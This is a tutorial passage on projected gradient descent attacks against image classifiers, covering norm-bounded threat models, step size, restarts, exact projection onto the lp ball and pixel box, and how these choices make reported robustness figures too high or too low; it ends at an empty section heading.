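# Projected gradient descent attacks: how clipping weakens them and how to judge the robustness they report

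## What a norm-bounded attack measures

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers use it mostly to test image classifiers. They run the attack on every image in a test set and report the classifier's robustness as the share of images it still labels correctly. Such attacks are called "norm-bounded" because they limit the norm of the change, a mathematical measure of its size.

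In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye attacked Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The network correctly labelled the original photograph of a cat. After Athalye changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, the network labelled it "guacamole" with high confidence, even when the picture was at an angle. A limit of 2/255 was enough for the upright photograph. Image files usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight brightness steps, about 3% of the range. Such a change is small but not always invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared images before and after an attack with the 8/255 limit. By a standard measure of perceptual difference, the attack altered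 them about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing, and close inspection revealed the change in a minority of them.

### The threat model

An adversarial example is a misclassified input that lies within the permitted distance of a correctly classified original. The requirement that the original be classified correctly matters for the counting later on. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the notion means little for an image the model already misclassifies. Athalye's attack was targeted, meaning that it aimed at one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, and most robustness figures are based on the success of untargeted attacks.

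A threat model states what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. PGD assumes white-box access, which means the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls this assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting images against the original model.

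In practice, white-box access gives the attacker a gradient. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. A loss function then measures the mismatch between these probabilities and the true label as one number. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single true class is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives that class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the pixel values. This derivative, the input gradient, has one number per pixel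 value. The number's sign shows which way to change that value to raise the loss, and its size shows how fast the loss changes.

The limit on the change is easiest to see in a picture of only two grey pixels, with values 0.50 and 0.98. Every such picture is a point in the plane, and an attacker with a limit of ε = 0.1 may move the point a little. How far depends on the norm. Suppose the attacker raises one pixel by 0.06 and lowers the other by 0.06:

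| Norm | What it measures | Shape of the ball in two dimensions | Size of this change | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | largest single change | square | 0.06 | yes |
| l2 | Euclidean length | circle | 0.085 | yes |
| l1 | sum of absolute changes | diamond | 0.12 | no |

The set of all points within ε of the original is called the lp ball, whatever its shape. The image format also requires pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, and this box constraint cuts off part of the ball when the original has very dark or very bright pixels. The allowed set is the set of points that satisfy both limits. Here the l∞ ball would let the second pixel range from 0.88 to 1.08, but the box constraint caps it at 1. The allowed set is therefore a rectangle, with the first pixel between 0.40 and 0.60 and the second between 0.88 and 1.00.

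CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. The usual limits on an attack are 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2, while ImageNet tests commonly use 4/255 for l∞. Limits in different norms are not directly comparable. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the l∞ limit, but the change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 limit. An l2 attacker could change a single value by 0.5, which the l∞ limit forbids. A robustness figure is therefore meaningful only with its norm and ε. Carlini and Wagner also caution that no such distance perfectly measures how similar images look to people.

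### Two ways to state the attacker's problem

Write x for the original image, y for its true label, x′ for the altered image and L for the loss. PGD addresses this problem:

maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and every pixel value of x′ between 0 and 1.

The size of the change is fixed in advance and the attacker looks for the most damaging point within it. The alternative is to fix the damage and look for the least change:

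minimise ‖x′ − x‖ₚ over all x′ that the classifier gets wrong, again with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) calls these the max-loss form and the min-radius form. The max-loss form gives a yes or no for each image at one chosen ε. The min-radius form gives a distance for each image, and Liang et al. prefer it for evaluation because those distances give the accuracy at any ε. A separate family of attacks, called minimum-norm attacks, tries to solve the min-radius form. Most published robustness figures still refer to a fixed ε.

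Maximising the loss is also only a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is a wrong label. With ten classes and cross-entropy, a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error, because the true class has a probability below one tenth and some other class must exceed it. If the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the true class has more than half the probability, so the answer must be correct. Between these values, the label depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

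### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a model's true robust accuracy as the share of test images that it classifies correctly at every point of the allowed set. Checking every point is computationally intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails.

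In that count, a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. A successful attack produces an image that proves the classifier can be fooled in that case, and anyone can verify it by checking the label and measuring the distance from the original. A failed attack shows only that one search, from a particular starting point and with a particular number of steps, found nothing. The search may have missed an adversarial example elsewhere in the allowed set, because the loss of a neural network has many local peaks and no gradient method is guaranteed to find the highest one.

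Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack breaks 400 of those 900, leaving 500 and a measured robust accuracy of 50%. (Some papers instead report the attack's success rate, which is 400 out of 900, or 44%.) A stronger attack then breaks 60 of the remaining 500, and the measured robust accuracy falls to 44%, although the model has not changed. Both robust accuracy figures are upper bounds on the model's robustness, and 44% is the tighter one. Further attacks can lower the bound but not raise it, provided the evaluator counts an image as broken once any attack breaks it.

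Robustness is overstated when the reported robust accuracy is higher than the true one because the attack missed adversarial inputs. In the example, the reported 50% was at least six percentage points too high. Other gaps have been much larger. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first, appeared to cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

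Sometimes arithmetic alone can show that a reported robustness is too high. Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy against attacks with ε = 0.7. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) replied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give all those grey images the same label, which is correct for only one in ten of them if the ten classes are equally common.

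Even smaller corrections can change which model ranks first. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, scores entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lists a lower figure where someone has found one. On its CIFAR-10 table for l∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. A stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%, below a rival at 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still names MeanSparse as the most robust model, based on its AutoAttack score. Two other entries on the table fell much further, from 71.28% to 64.20% and from 18.50% to 7.40%.

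An attack's upper bound on robust accuracy is far more informative when there is also a lower bound. For some networks, a mathematical proof can provide one by showing for which images no point in the allowed set changes the label. RobustBench lists one such network with 32.24% of images proved safe and 32.64% surviving attack, so the true value lies within an interval of 0.4 points. However, the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Such proofs remain hard to obtain for large networks, and most entries on the leaderboard have only an upper bound.

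This argument assumes that every image counted as broken lies in the allowed set. Robustness is understated when the reported robust accuracy is below the true one because invalid inputs were counted as successes. In the two-pixel picture, the point (0.55, 1.04) respects the l∞ limit of 0.1 but violates the box constraint, so a wrong label there is not evidence against the classifier. If 20 of the 460 broken images in the example were invalid in this way and the attack had found no valid replacements for them, the reported robust accuracy should have been 46%, not 44%. An evaluation can overstate and understate robustness at once, and the two errors may partly cancel.

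### Adversarial training and the fast gradient sign method

Most of the models in later sections get their robustness from adversarial training, the most widely studied family of defences. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the highest loss that an attacker can reach within the allowed set for each training example, and the outer problem is to choose the weights that minimise the average of those losses. In practice, the trainer attacks the current network on each batch of images, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats. This greatly improves robustness. An ordinary network on the RobustBench table has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the top entry has 93.68% and 73.71%. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary networks of the same or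 a closely related architecture and found average drops of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and norm.

Adversarial training needs an attack that is cheap enough to run on every batch, and the first one was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), now mainly of historical interest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a single step:

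x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient and the sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. In the two-pixel picture, an input gradient of (2.0, −0.3) sends the point to (0.60, 0.88), a corner of the square. The second pixel moves as far as the first although its gradient is much smaller, because under an l∞ limit a change to one pixel uses up none of the allowance for another.

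The FGSM step increases the loss as much as possible within the ball if the loss is linear there. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the method to work, and that tiny changes matter because images have so many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by ε·m·n. With 3,072 inputs, weights of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is almost 1, although each input contributes only about 0.0003. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the step is exactly the worst case. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images of handwritten digits, and training on such images cut that to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size only cut it to 86.2%, so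 the benefit came from the direction of the change.

But the loss of a deep network curves within the ball, so a gradient taken at the original image can point the wrong way by the end of the step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared FGSM with attacks that take many small steps, using a separate random sample of 102 ImageNet photographs for each attack. With a limit of 8/255, FGSM reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 30.4%. Small steps away from the true class reduced it to 26.5%, and small steps towards the class the network had rated least likely reduced it to 0.0%.

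Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. RobustBench lists a model from the same work at 44.04% under AutoAttack. They also found that networks trained only on FGSM images with a large ε learned to resist the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no robustness against PGD. An evaluator who tested those networks only with FGSM would have wrongly reported that they were robust.

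## How to run a projected gradient descent attack

FGSM takes one step of size ε, while PGD takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the first version, the "basic iterative method", in 2016. It starts at the original image, changes every pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, clips the result back into the allowed set, and repeats. A year later, Mądry and colleagues presented the same loop as projected gradient descent, an old method for optimising a function over a restricted set, and started it from a random point. The method is called "descent" because optimisers usually minimise a function. The attack increases the loss by minimising its negative.

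### The algorithm

The evaluator first sets aside the images that the network already misclassifies, which count as errors without any attack. For every other image x with true label y, an l∞ attack with step size α and at most T steps runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting point x₀, either the original image or a random point of the allowed set.
2. Run the network on the current iterate xₜ. If the label is wrong, save xₜ and stop, because the attack has succeeded.
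3. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at xₜ with respect to the pixel values.
4. Take a step: z = xₜ + α · sign(g).
5. Project z onto the allowed set to get xₜ₊₁. Under an l∞ limit, this means clipping each coordinate to the interval from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε), where x is the original value of that coordinate.
6. Go back to line 2 until T steps have passed, then test the last iterate as well. If the network still classifies it correctly, restart from another random point or record that the image survived.

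Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. The success test in line 2 adds almost no computation because it uses the same logits that the gradient requires.

### Deriving the step direction

Line 4 uses only the sign of the gradient because of the shape of the l∞ ball. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so a small step v changes it by about g·v, the sum of each gradient entry times the change in that coordinate. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, define the steepest direction as the v that makes g·v largest among all steps of size at most α. They measure the step in the same norm as the ball, as most attacks do, so the steepest direction depends on the norm.

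Under l∞, each coordinate can move by up to α regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately. Coordinates with a positive gradient move up by α and those with a negative gradient move down by α, so v = α · sign(g). This is the FGSM step with α in place of ε.

Under l2, a single limit α applies to the length of the whole step v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·v is at most ‖g‖₂ · ‖v‖₂, with equality only when v points in the direction of g. The best step is therefore v = α · g/‖g‖₂, which is the gradient rescaled to length α.

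Under l1, the allowance is the sum of the absolute changes. Moving coordinate i by a small amount raises the loss by |gᵢ| per unit, so the attacker does best by spending all of α on the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the same three solutions. For the gradient (2.0, −0.3) from the earlier FGSM example and α = 0.01, they are:

| Norm | Best step | Predicted rise in the loss |
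|---|---|---|
| l∞ | (0.0100, −0.0100) | 0.0230 |
| l2 | (0.0099, −0.0015) | 0.0202 |
| l1 | (0.0100, 0) | 0.0200 |

The l∞ step gains the most because a square of half-width α contains the circle and the diamond of the same radius.

In all three cases the length of the step depends only on α, not on the size of the gradient. This matters because the gradient at an unmodified image is typically too small for a step proportional to it to make much progress, as Maini and colleagues note. Mądry and colleagues also normalise their l2 steps to a fixed length, which makes the step size easier to tune.

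The one-coordinate rule for l1 works badly in practice. Maini and colleagues allowed a total l1 change of 12 on CIFAR-10. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so an attacker has to alter at least 12 values to use the full allowance, and moving one value per step is slow. For this reason, CleverHans, a widely used attack library, doesn't allow an l1 limit in its PGD code and recommends an attack that moves several coordinates at once. *Mind the box* (2021) gives a theoretical justification for moving several coordinates. When the derivation includes the box constraint, a pixel close to 0 or 1 may not have room for the whole step, so the steepest direction spreads over more coordinates.

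### Four steps by hand

This example returns to the two-pixel picture, with original values 0.50 and 0.98, ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. The first pixel can range from 0.47 to 0.53. The l∞ limit would let the second range from 0.95 to 1.01, but the box constraint lowers its maximum to 1.00. We assume that the attack starts at the original picture and that both gradients stay positive throughout.

| Step | Point before clipping | Point after clipping | What clipping changed |
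|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.51, 0.99) | (0.51, 0.99) | nothing |
| 2 | (0.52, 1.00) | (0.52, 1.00) | nothing |
| 3 | (0.53, 1.01) | (0.53, 1.00) | second pixel, because of the box |
| 4 | (0.54, 1.01) | (0.53, 1.00) | first pixel because of ε, second because of the box |

The fourth step does not change the picture, and neither will any further steps until one of the gradients changes sign. The first pixel has moved by the full 0.03 allowed, while the second has moved by only 0.02 and cannot move any further.

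### Starting point

Starting from the clean input makes the attack repeatable, apart from rounding, if the network and settings stay the same. It also puts every corner of the l∞ ball within ε in each coordinate, whereas a random start may leave a coordinate almost 2ε from the target edge. Doldo and colleagues used a clean start with 1,000 steps, and on four of five ImageNet models they measured robust accuracy within one percentage point of the result from AutoAttack, which takes more computation.

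Starting from a random point near the original image can help because the gradient at the image itself may be misleading. Training can make the loss flat or jagged close to the images while adversarial examples remain a little further out, which is one form of gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, reports that random starts can shrink the perturbation an attack needs by 10%. The guidelines recommend trying random starts at least once to check that the result does not change much, and cite earlier work in which at least 10 random starts were effective. They also warn against reporting the basic iterative method and PGD as two separate tests, since they differ mainly in their starting point.

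### Step size

The step size α should be large enough for each coordinate to reach the edge of the ball within T steps. A coordinate can move at most T·α in that time. It must move ε to reach the edge from a clean start, and up to 2ε from a random start. Mądry and colleagues set α = 2.5 · ε/100 for some of their 100-step attacks, so each coordinate can move up to 2.5ε in total. This is enough to reach the edge from any starting point and then move some distance along it.

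Their best-known setting for MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, does not meet that standard. It uses 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so a coordinate can move at most 0.40. A pixel that starts 0.25 below its original value can end no more than 0.15 above it, which is half of what the limit allows. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes the same problem in attacks confined to a subspace of the possible changes. With some standard step sizes, the perturbation never reached the edge of the ball, so the effective limit was significantly lower than ε. A robustness figure from such an attack comes from a weaker test than the stated ε implies.

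Steps can also be too large. With α = 2ε, every coordinate with a nonzero gradient lands on one end of its interval wherever it started, so the attack can only jump between corners of the allowed set. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum (which carries part of the previous move into the next one). Steps of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. Steps of 2ε were best mainly against defences that masked their gradients, where long jumps helped the search get past the region with useless gradients. CleverHans rejects any step larger than ε, so its users cannot try steps of 2ε.

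A step of ε/4 is therefore a reasonable first choice, but the best value varies by model. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports tuning the attack against its own model at ε = 8/255 and finding that a step of 0.01, about a third of ε, made the attack stronger than a step of 0.007 did. Authors who test their own defence with a single untuned step size can easily miss such a difference. Some attacks set the step size automatically.

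### Number of steps

Most images that PGD can break are broken within a few steps. Doldo and colleagues attacked 12 robust models with a step size of ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps. For every model, the median number of steps needed to break an image, among those the attack broke, was 2 or 3. Three such steps from a clean start can change each pixel by at most three quarters of ε, so at least half of the broken images had an adversarial example within three quarters of the permitted distance.

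For 11 of the 12 models, the average number of steps to a successful attack was higher than the median (in one case 7.96 against 2), because a few images took many more steps. Doldo and colleagues say that some images can need thousands. An evaluator cannot tell in advance which images these are, so has to keep attacking each one until the model misclassifies it, the attack visibly begins to cycle, or the step budget runs out. For one CIFAR-10 model in their study, the attack took about 13,000 steps in total on the 2,768 images where it succeeded and 6.2 million on the 6,201 where it failed.

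Those counts come from an attack that stops at the first success. Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, doesn't check for success and always runs all T steps. At 1,000 steps per image, the 2,768 easy images would have taken 2.8 million steps instead of 13,000. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues against giving all images the same number of steps. It treats images that survive 2,000 steps as hard to attack and gives them lower priority, so that the attack breaks more images within a fixed total number of steps.

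For a single run, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests plotting the attack's success against the number of steps until the curve flattens, then doubling the number of steps to confirm that nothing changes. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a limit of 8/255, white-box attacks that move by one brightness level per step generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though the paper also mentions a defence that took a million. There is little reason for the threat model to restrict the number of steps, since hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

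A flat loss curve shows only that a run has stopped improving. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, often at a value that a better attack exceeds, and they call it misleading to judge an attack's strength by its number of steps. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), for example, raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, which looks like convergence. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and got 52.9%. Mosbach used a subset of 1,000 images, so sampling error could explain a point or two of the gap, but probably not all of it.

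### Restarts

Restarts help because different starting points lead to different local peaks of the loss. If one run breaks a given image with probability q, at least one of r independent runs breaks it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ʳ. For an image with q = 0.001, a single run almost always fails, while 1,000 runs succeed 63% of the time and 10,000 almost always do.

How much the attack's settings matter depends on the defence. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested ordinary adversarial training and two defences that need little computation and constrain a network's logits during training. The table gives the robust accuracy of their MNIST models at ε = 0.3 under the common default settings and under an attack with larger steps, more steps and many starting points.

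| Defence | 40 steps of 0.01, one run | 200 steps of 0.196, one run | 200 steps of 0.196, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

With the default settings, logit squeezing seemed to protect seven images in ten, nearly all of them because the attack was too weak. The adversarially trained network lost seven points, which is enough to change a ranking, but it kept most of its robustness. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar, smaller effect on their own MNIST network. Its accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 91.8% after one run of 100 steps, 90.4% after twenty runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% after twenty runs of 100 steps. The twenty 40-step runs took eight times as much computation as the single 100-step run.

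Restarts can add almost nothing to the attack on newer models. Doldo and colleagues added restarts to their attack on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models while keeping the total at 500 steps per image. Robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points, and for two models it rose very slightly. All seven models came from RobustBench, whose entries have already been tested with AutoAttack, so these results are weak evidence about a new, untested defence. For such a defence, a sensible plan is to tune the step size and number of steps on a few hundred images, then run at least ten restarts on the images the attack hasn't broken. More restarts are needed if the tenth still breaks new images.

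### Which iterate to keep

With a fixed step size, a step can overshoot a peak and lower the loss, so an image that the network misclassified after step 5 may be correctly classified again after step 40. CleverHans returns only the last iterate, and an evaluator who tests just that image will count the attack as a failure. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* avoids this by checking for an adversarial example at every step of every restart.

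Keeping the iterate with the highest loss is better than keeping the last one, but it can still miss a successful attack, because an iterate with a higher loss is not always misclassified. Suppose that at one iterate the network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.45 and 0.15. The loss is 0.92 and the network misclassifies the input. At a later iterate the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, in the same order. The loss has risen to 1.05, but the network now classifies the input correctly. An attack that stored only the highest-loss iterate would discard the earlier success, so the test in line 2 has to check the predicted label.

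If the user passes no label to the attack, CleverHans uses the network's own prediction as the label to move away from. This makes no difference for correctly classified images. But if the network already misclassifies an image, the attack may push it into the correct class, and the evaluator would then count an original error as a robust success. Setting misclassified images aside at the start prevents this.

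### The claim of a universal first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss, would find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a system need only be secure against attackers with limited computing power.

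As evidence, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the l∞ ball around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The runs had reached many separate peaks of almost the same height. Their end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, the angles between them were close to 90°, and the loss dipped along the straight line from one to another. Networks trained against PGD also resisted the other attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, the network kept 46.8% accuracy under PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss function and 45.8% under standard PGD.

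But similar losses do not show that the runs found the maximum. All 100,000 runs used the same method and differed only in their starting points, so they would tend to miss the same maxima. If only one random start in a million led to a higher maximum, 100,000 runs would miss it about 90% of the time. Regions that small are common in high dimensions. A box that covers 99% of the permitted range in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates fills only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the ball. Random starts will practically never land in it, and PGD can reach it only if the gradients outside lead there. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values, and lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, repeat the caveat.

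Mosbach and colleagues found a case like the one in the caveat when they plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs around single MNIST images for the network with clean logit pairing. For some images, the loss passed 2.30 only from a good starting point. With ten classes, a loss above that level guarantees an error. So an evaluator cannot assume that a new defence will show the tight clusters that Mądry and colleagues saw in the networks they examined.

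A second failure involved Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network, which they had trained against l∞ attacks and then tested with l2 attacks. PGD found few adversarial examples even at an l2 limit of 4.5. Mądry and colleagues first took this as a sign of significant resistance, but withdrew that reading in a later version of the paper. Changes of that size can alter which digit a person sees, so real robustness was unlikely, and an attack that uses only the network's labels, without gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile than PGD had suggested. The network had learned filters that cut off pixel values at a threshold, which probably masked the gradients that PGD needs.

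An attack that doesn't use gradients cannot strictly refute a conjecture about attacks that do. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD is a more direct test because, like PGD, it is a first-order attack. With cross-entropy as the loss, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. The average difference was small, with a robust accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest single fixed-step version. The conjecture is therefore a fair approximation for typical adversarially trained networks. It is least reliable for defences that distort the loss around each image, which are the ones that most need testing.

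## Projecting onto the allowed set when two constraints overlap

After each gradient step, the attack should return to the nearest point in the allowed set, which is the overlap of the lp ball and the box. "Nearest" means nearest in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the ball. Under an l∞ limit, clipping finds this point exactly. Under l2 and l1 limits, many attacks project onto the ball and then clip to the box. This gives a valid point, but often not the nearest one, and can leave part of the permitted change unused.

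The same example applies to all three norms. A picture has two pixels with original values 0.9 and 0.5. Before projection, the gradient step adds 0.6 to each, and ε is 0.5. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, and the second by 0.5. The pairs below are changes from the original, so (0.1, 0.5) means the picture (1.0, 1.0).

### One interval per pixel under l∞

The l∞ limit and the box each apply to every pixel separately, so together they leave one interval per pixel. The squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per pixel, so the attack minimises it by moving each pixel to the nearest value in its interval. In the example, the first pixel's change must lie between −0.5 and 0.1 and the second's between −0.5 and 0.5, so clipping turns the change (0.6, 0.6) into (0.1, 0.5).

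The order of the constraints makes no difference here. Clipping to the ball gives (0.5, 0.5), and then clipping to the box gives (0.1, 0.5). Clipping to the box first also gives (0.1, 0.5), which clipping to the ball leaves unchanged. Liang and colleagues prove that both orders always give the exact l∞ projection. The two intervals for a pixel always overlap because the original value lies in both. Since the projection is exact, if clipping weakens an l∞ attack, it must do so through its effect on later steps.

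### A shared allowance under l2

An l2 limit applies to the length of the whole change, so changing one pixel less leaves room to change another more. To project onto the l2 ball alone, an attack rescales any change longer than ε to length ε. With ε = 0.5, the attempted change (0.6, 0.6) has length 0.849 and is rescaled to (0.354, 0.354). Clipping to the box then cuts the first entry to 0.1, the most that pixel can increase, but does not raise the second entry to compensate. The result has length 0.367, which leaves about a quarter of the allowed length unused.

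Clipping first gives (0.1, 0.5), which has length 0.510, and rescaling then gives (0.098, 0.490). This uses the full allowance and almost matches the exact answer. A small error remains because rescaling also shrinks the first pixel's change, which was already at its best value of 0.1.

*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) treats the exact projection as a constrained minimisation problem. For l2, it can be solved by minimising the squared distance from the attempted change plus μ times the squared length of the new change. The solution divides each pixel's attempted change by 1 + μ, then clips the result to the interval the box allows for that pixel. The attack raises μ from zero until the clipped change has length ε. In the example, this happens at 1 + μ = 1.225, which gives 0.490 for both pixels before clipping and (0.100, 0.490) after it.

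The table compares the methods for all three norms. The l1 rows are derived below.

| Limit | Method | Resulting change | Allowance used, out of 0.5 | Distance from attempted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | either order (exact) | (0.100, 0.500) | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| l2 | ball, then box | (0.100, 0.354) | 0.367 | 0.557 |
| l2 | box, then ball | (0.098, 0.490) | 0.500 | 0.514 |
| l2 | exact | (0.100, 0.490) | 0.500 | 0.512 |
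| l1 | ball, then box | (0.100, 0.250) | 0.350 | 0.610 |
| l1 | box, then ball | (0.050, 0.450) | 0.500 | 0.570 |
| l1 | exact | (0.100, 0.400) | 0.500 | 0.539 |

Liang and colleagues prove that clipping to the box and rescaling the change, in either order, always gives a valid point but not always the exact l2 projection. Clipping can only move a pixel closer to its original value, so it never lengthens the change. Rescaling shrinks every entry of the change by the same factor, so an image inside the box stays there. The shortcut therefore never produces invalid adversarial examples. It can weaken an attack and so overstate robustness, but it cannot understate it. Repeating the two operations changes nothing, because the point already satisfies both constraints after one pass.

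Further gradient steps recover some of the lost allowance, and smaller steps recover more. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way and the attack repeatedly adds (0.6, 0.6), projecting onto the ball and then the box each time, the change settles at about (0.10, 0.41). With steps of (0.05, 0.05), it settles at about (0.10, 0.48), close to the exact answer. An attack that starts with long steps therefore loses more at first than one that takes short steps throughout.

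At the usual CIFAR-10 L2 limit of 0.5, the order of the projections probably matters little for most photographs. A change of that length, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, moves each by only 0.009, or about two brightness steps, so the box mainly affects values that are already almost black or white. The order can matter more for images with large areas of pure black or white, such as MNIST digits.

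### The exact projection for l1

The l1 case is the most serious, partly because the limit is much larger. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 12, an attack often changes a few pixel values by a large amount, and many of those values reach 0 or 1.

To project onto the l1 ball alone, an attack shrinks every change by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, and chooses λ so that the sizes of the changes add up to ε. In the example, λ is 0.35 and the result is (0.25, 0.25). Clipping this to the box gives (0.1, 0.25), which leaves 0.15 of ε unused. Clipping to the box first and then projecting onto the ball uses all of ε, but it gives (0.05, 0.45) because the projection also subtracts 0.05 from the first pixel's change.

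In *Mind the box*, Croce and Hein derive the exact projection. Let rᵢ be the size of the attempted change to pixel value i, and γᵢ the room it has in that direction before it reaches 0 or 1. The size of the projected change is

max(0, min(rᵢ − λ, γᵢ)).

If the sizes of the changes add up to no more than ε after clipping to the box, λ is zero. Otherwise the attack chooses λ so that the sizes after projection add up to exactly ε. Unlike the shortcut, this method accounts for how far each pixel can change when it sets λ, so it doesn't count changes beyond the box toward ε.

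Finding λ takes little computation. As λ grows, the total follows a series of straight segments, and its slope can change only where λ equals some rᵢ or rᵢ − γᵢ. The algorithm sorts these values and goes through them in order until the total drops to ε. In the example, both attempted changes are 0.6, and the pixels have room for changes of 0.1 and 0.5. The total stays at 0.6 until λ reaches 0.1. Then the second pixel's change shrinks while the first stays at 0.1, and at λ = 0.2 the total is 0.5, which gives (0.1, 0.4). For an image with d pixel values, the time grows as d log d, the same rate as for the l1 ball alone. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 steps each, the full attack that Croce and Hein built on this projection took 27 seconds. SLIDE, an earlier l1 version of PGD by Tramèr and Boneh, took about 25 seconds.

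### What the shortcut hides

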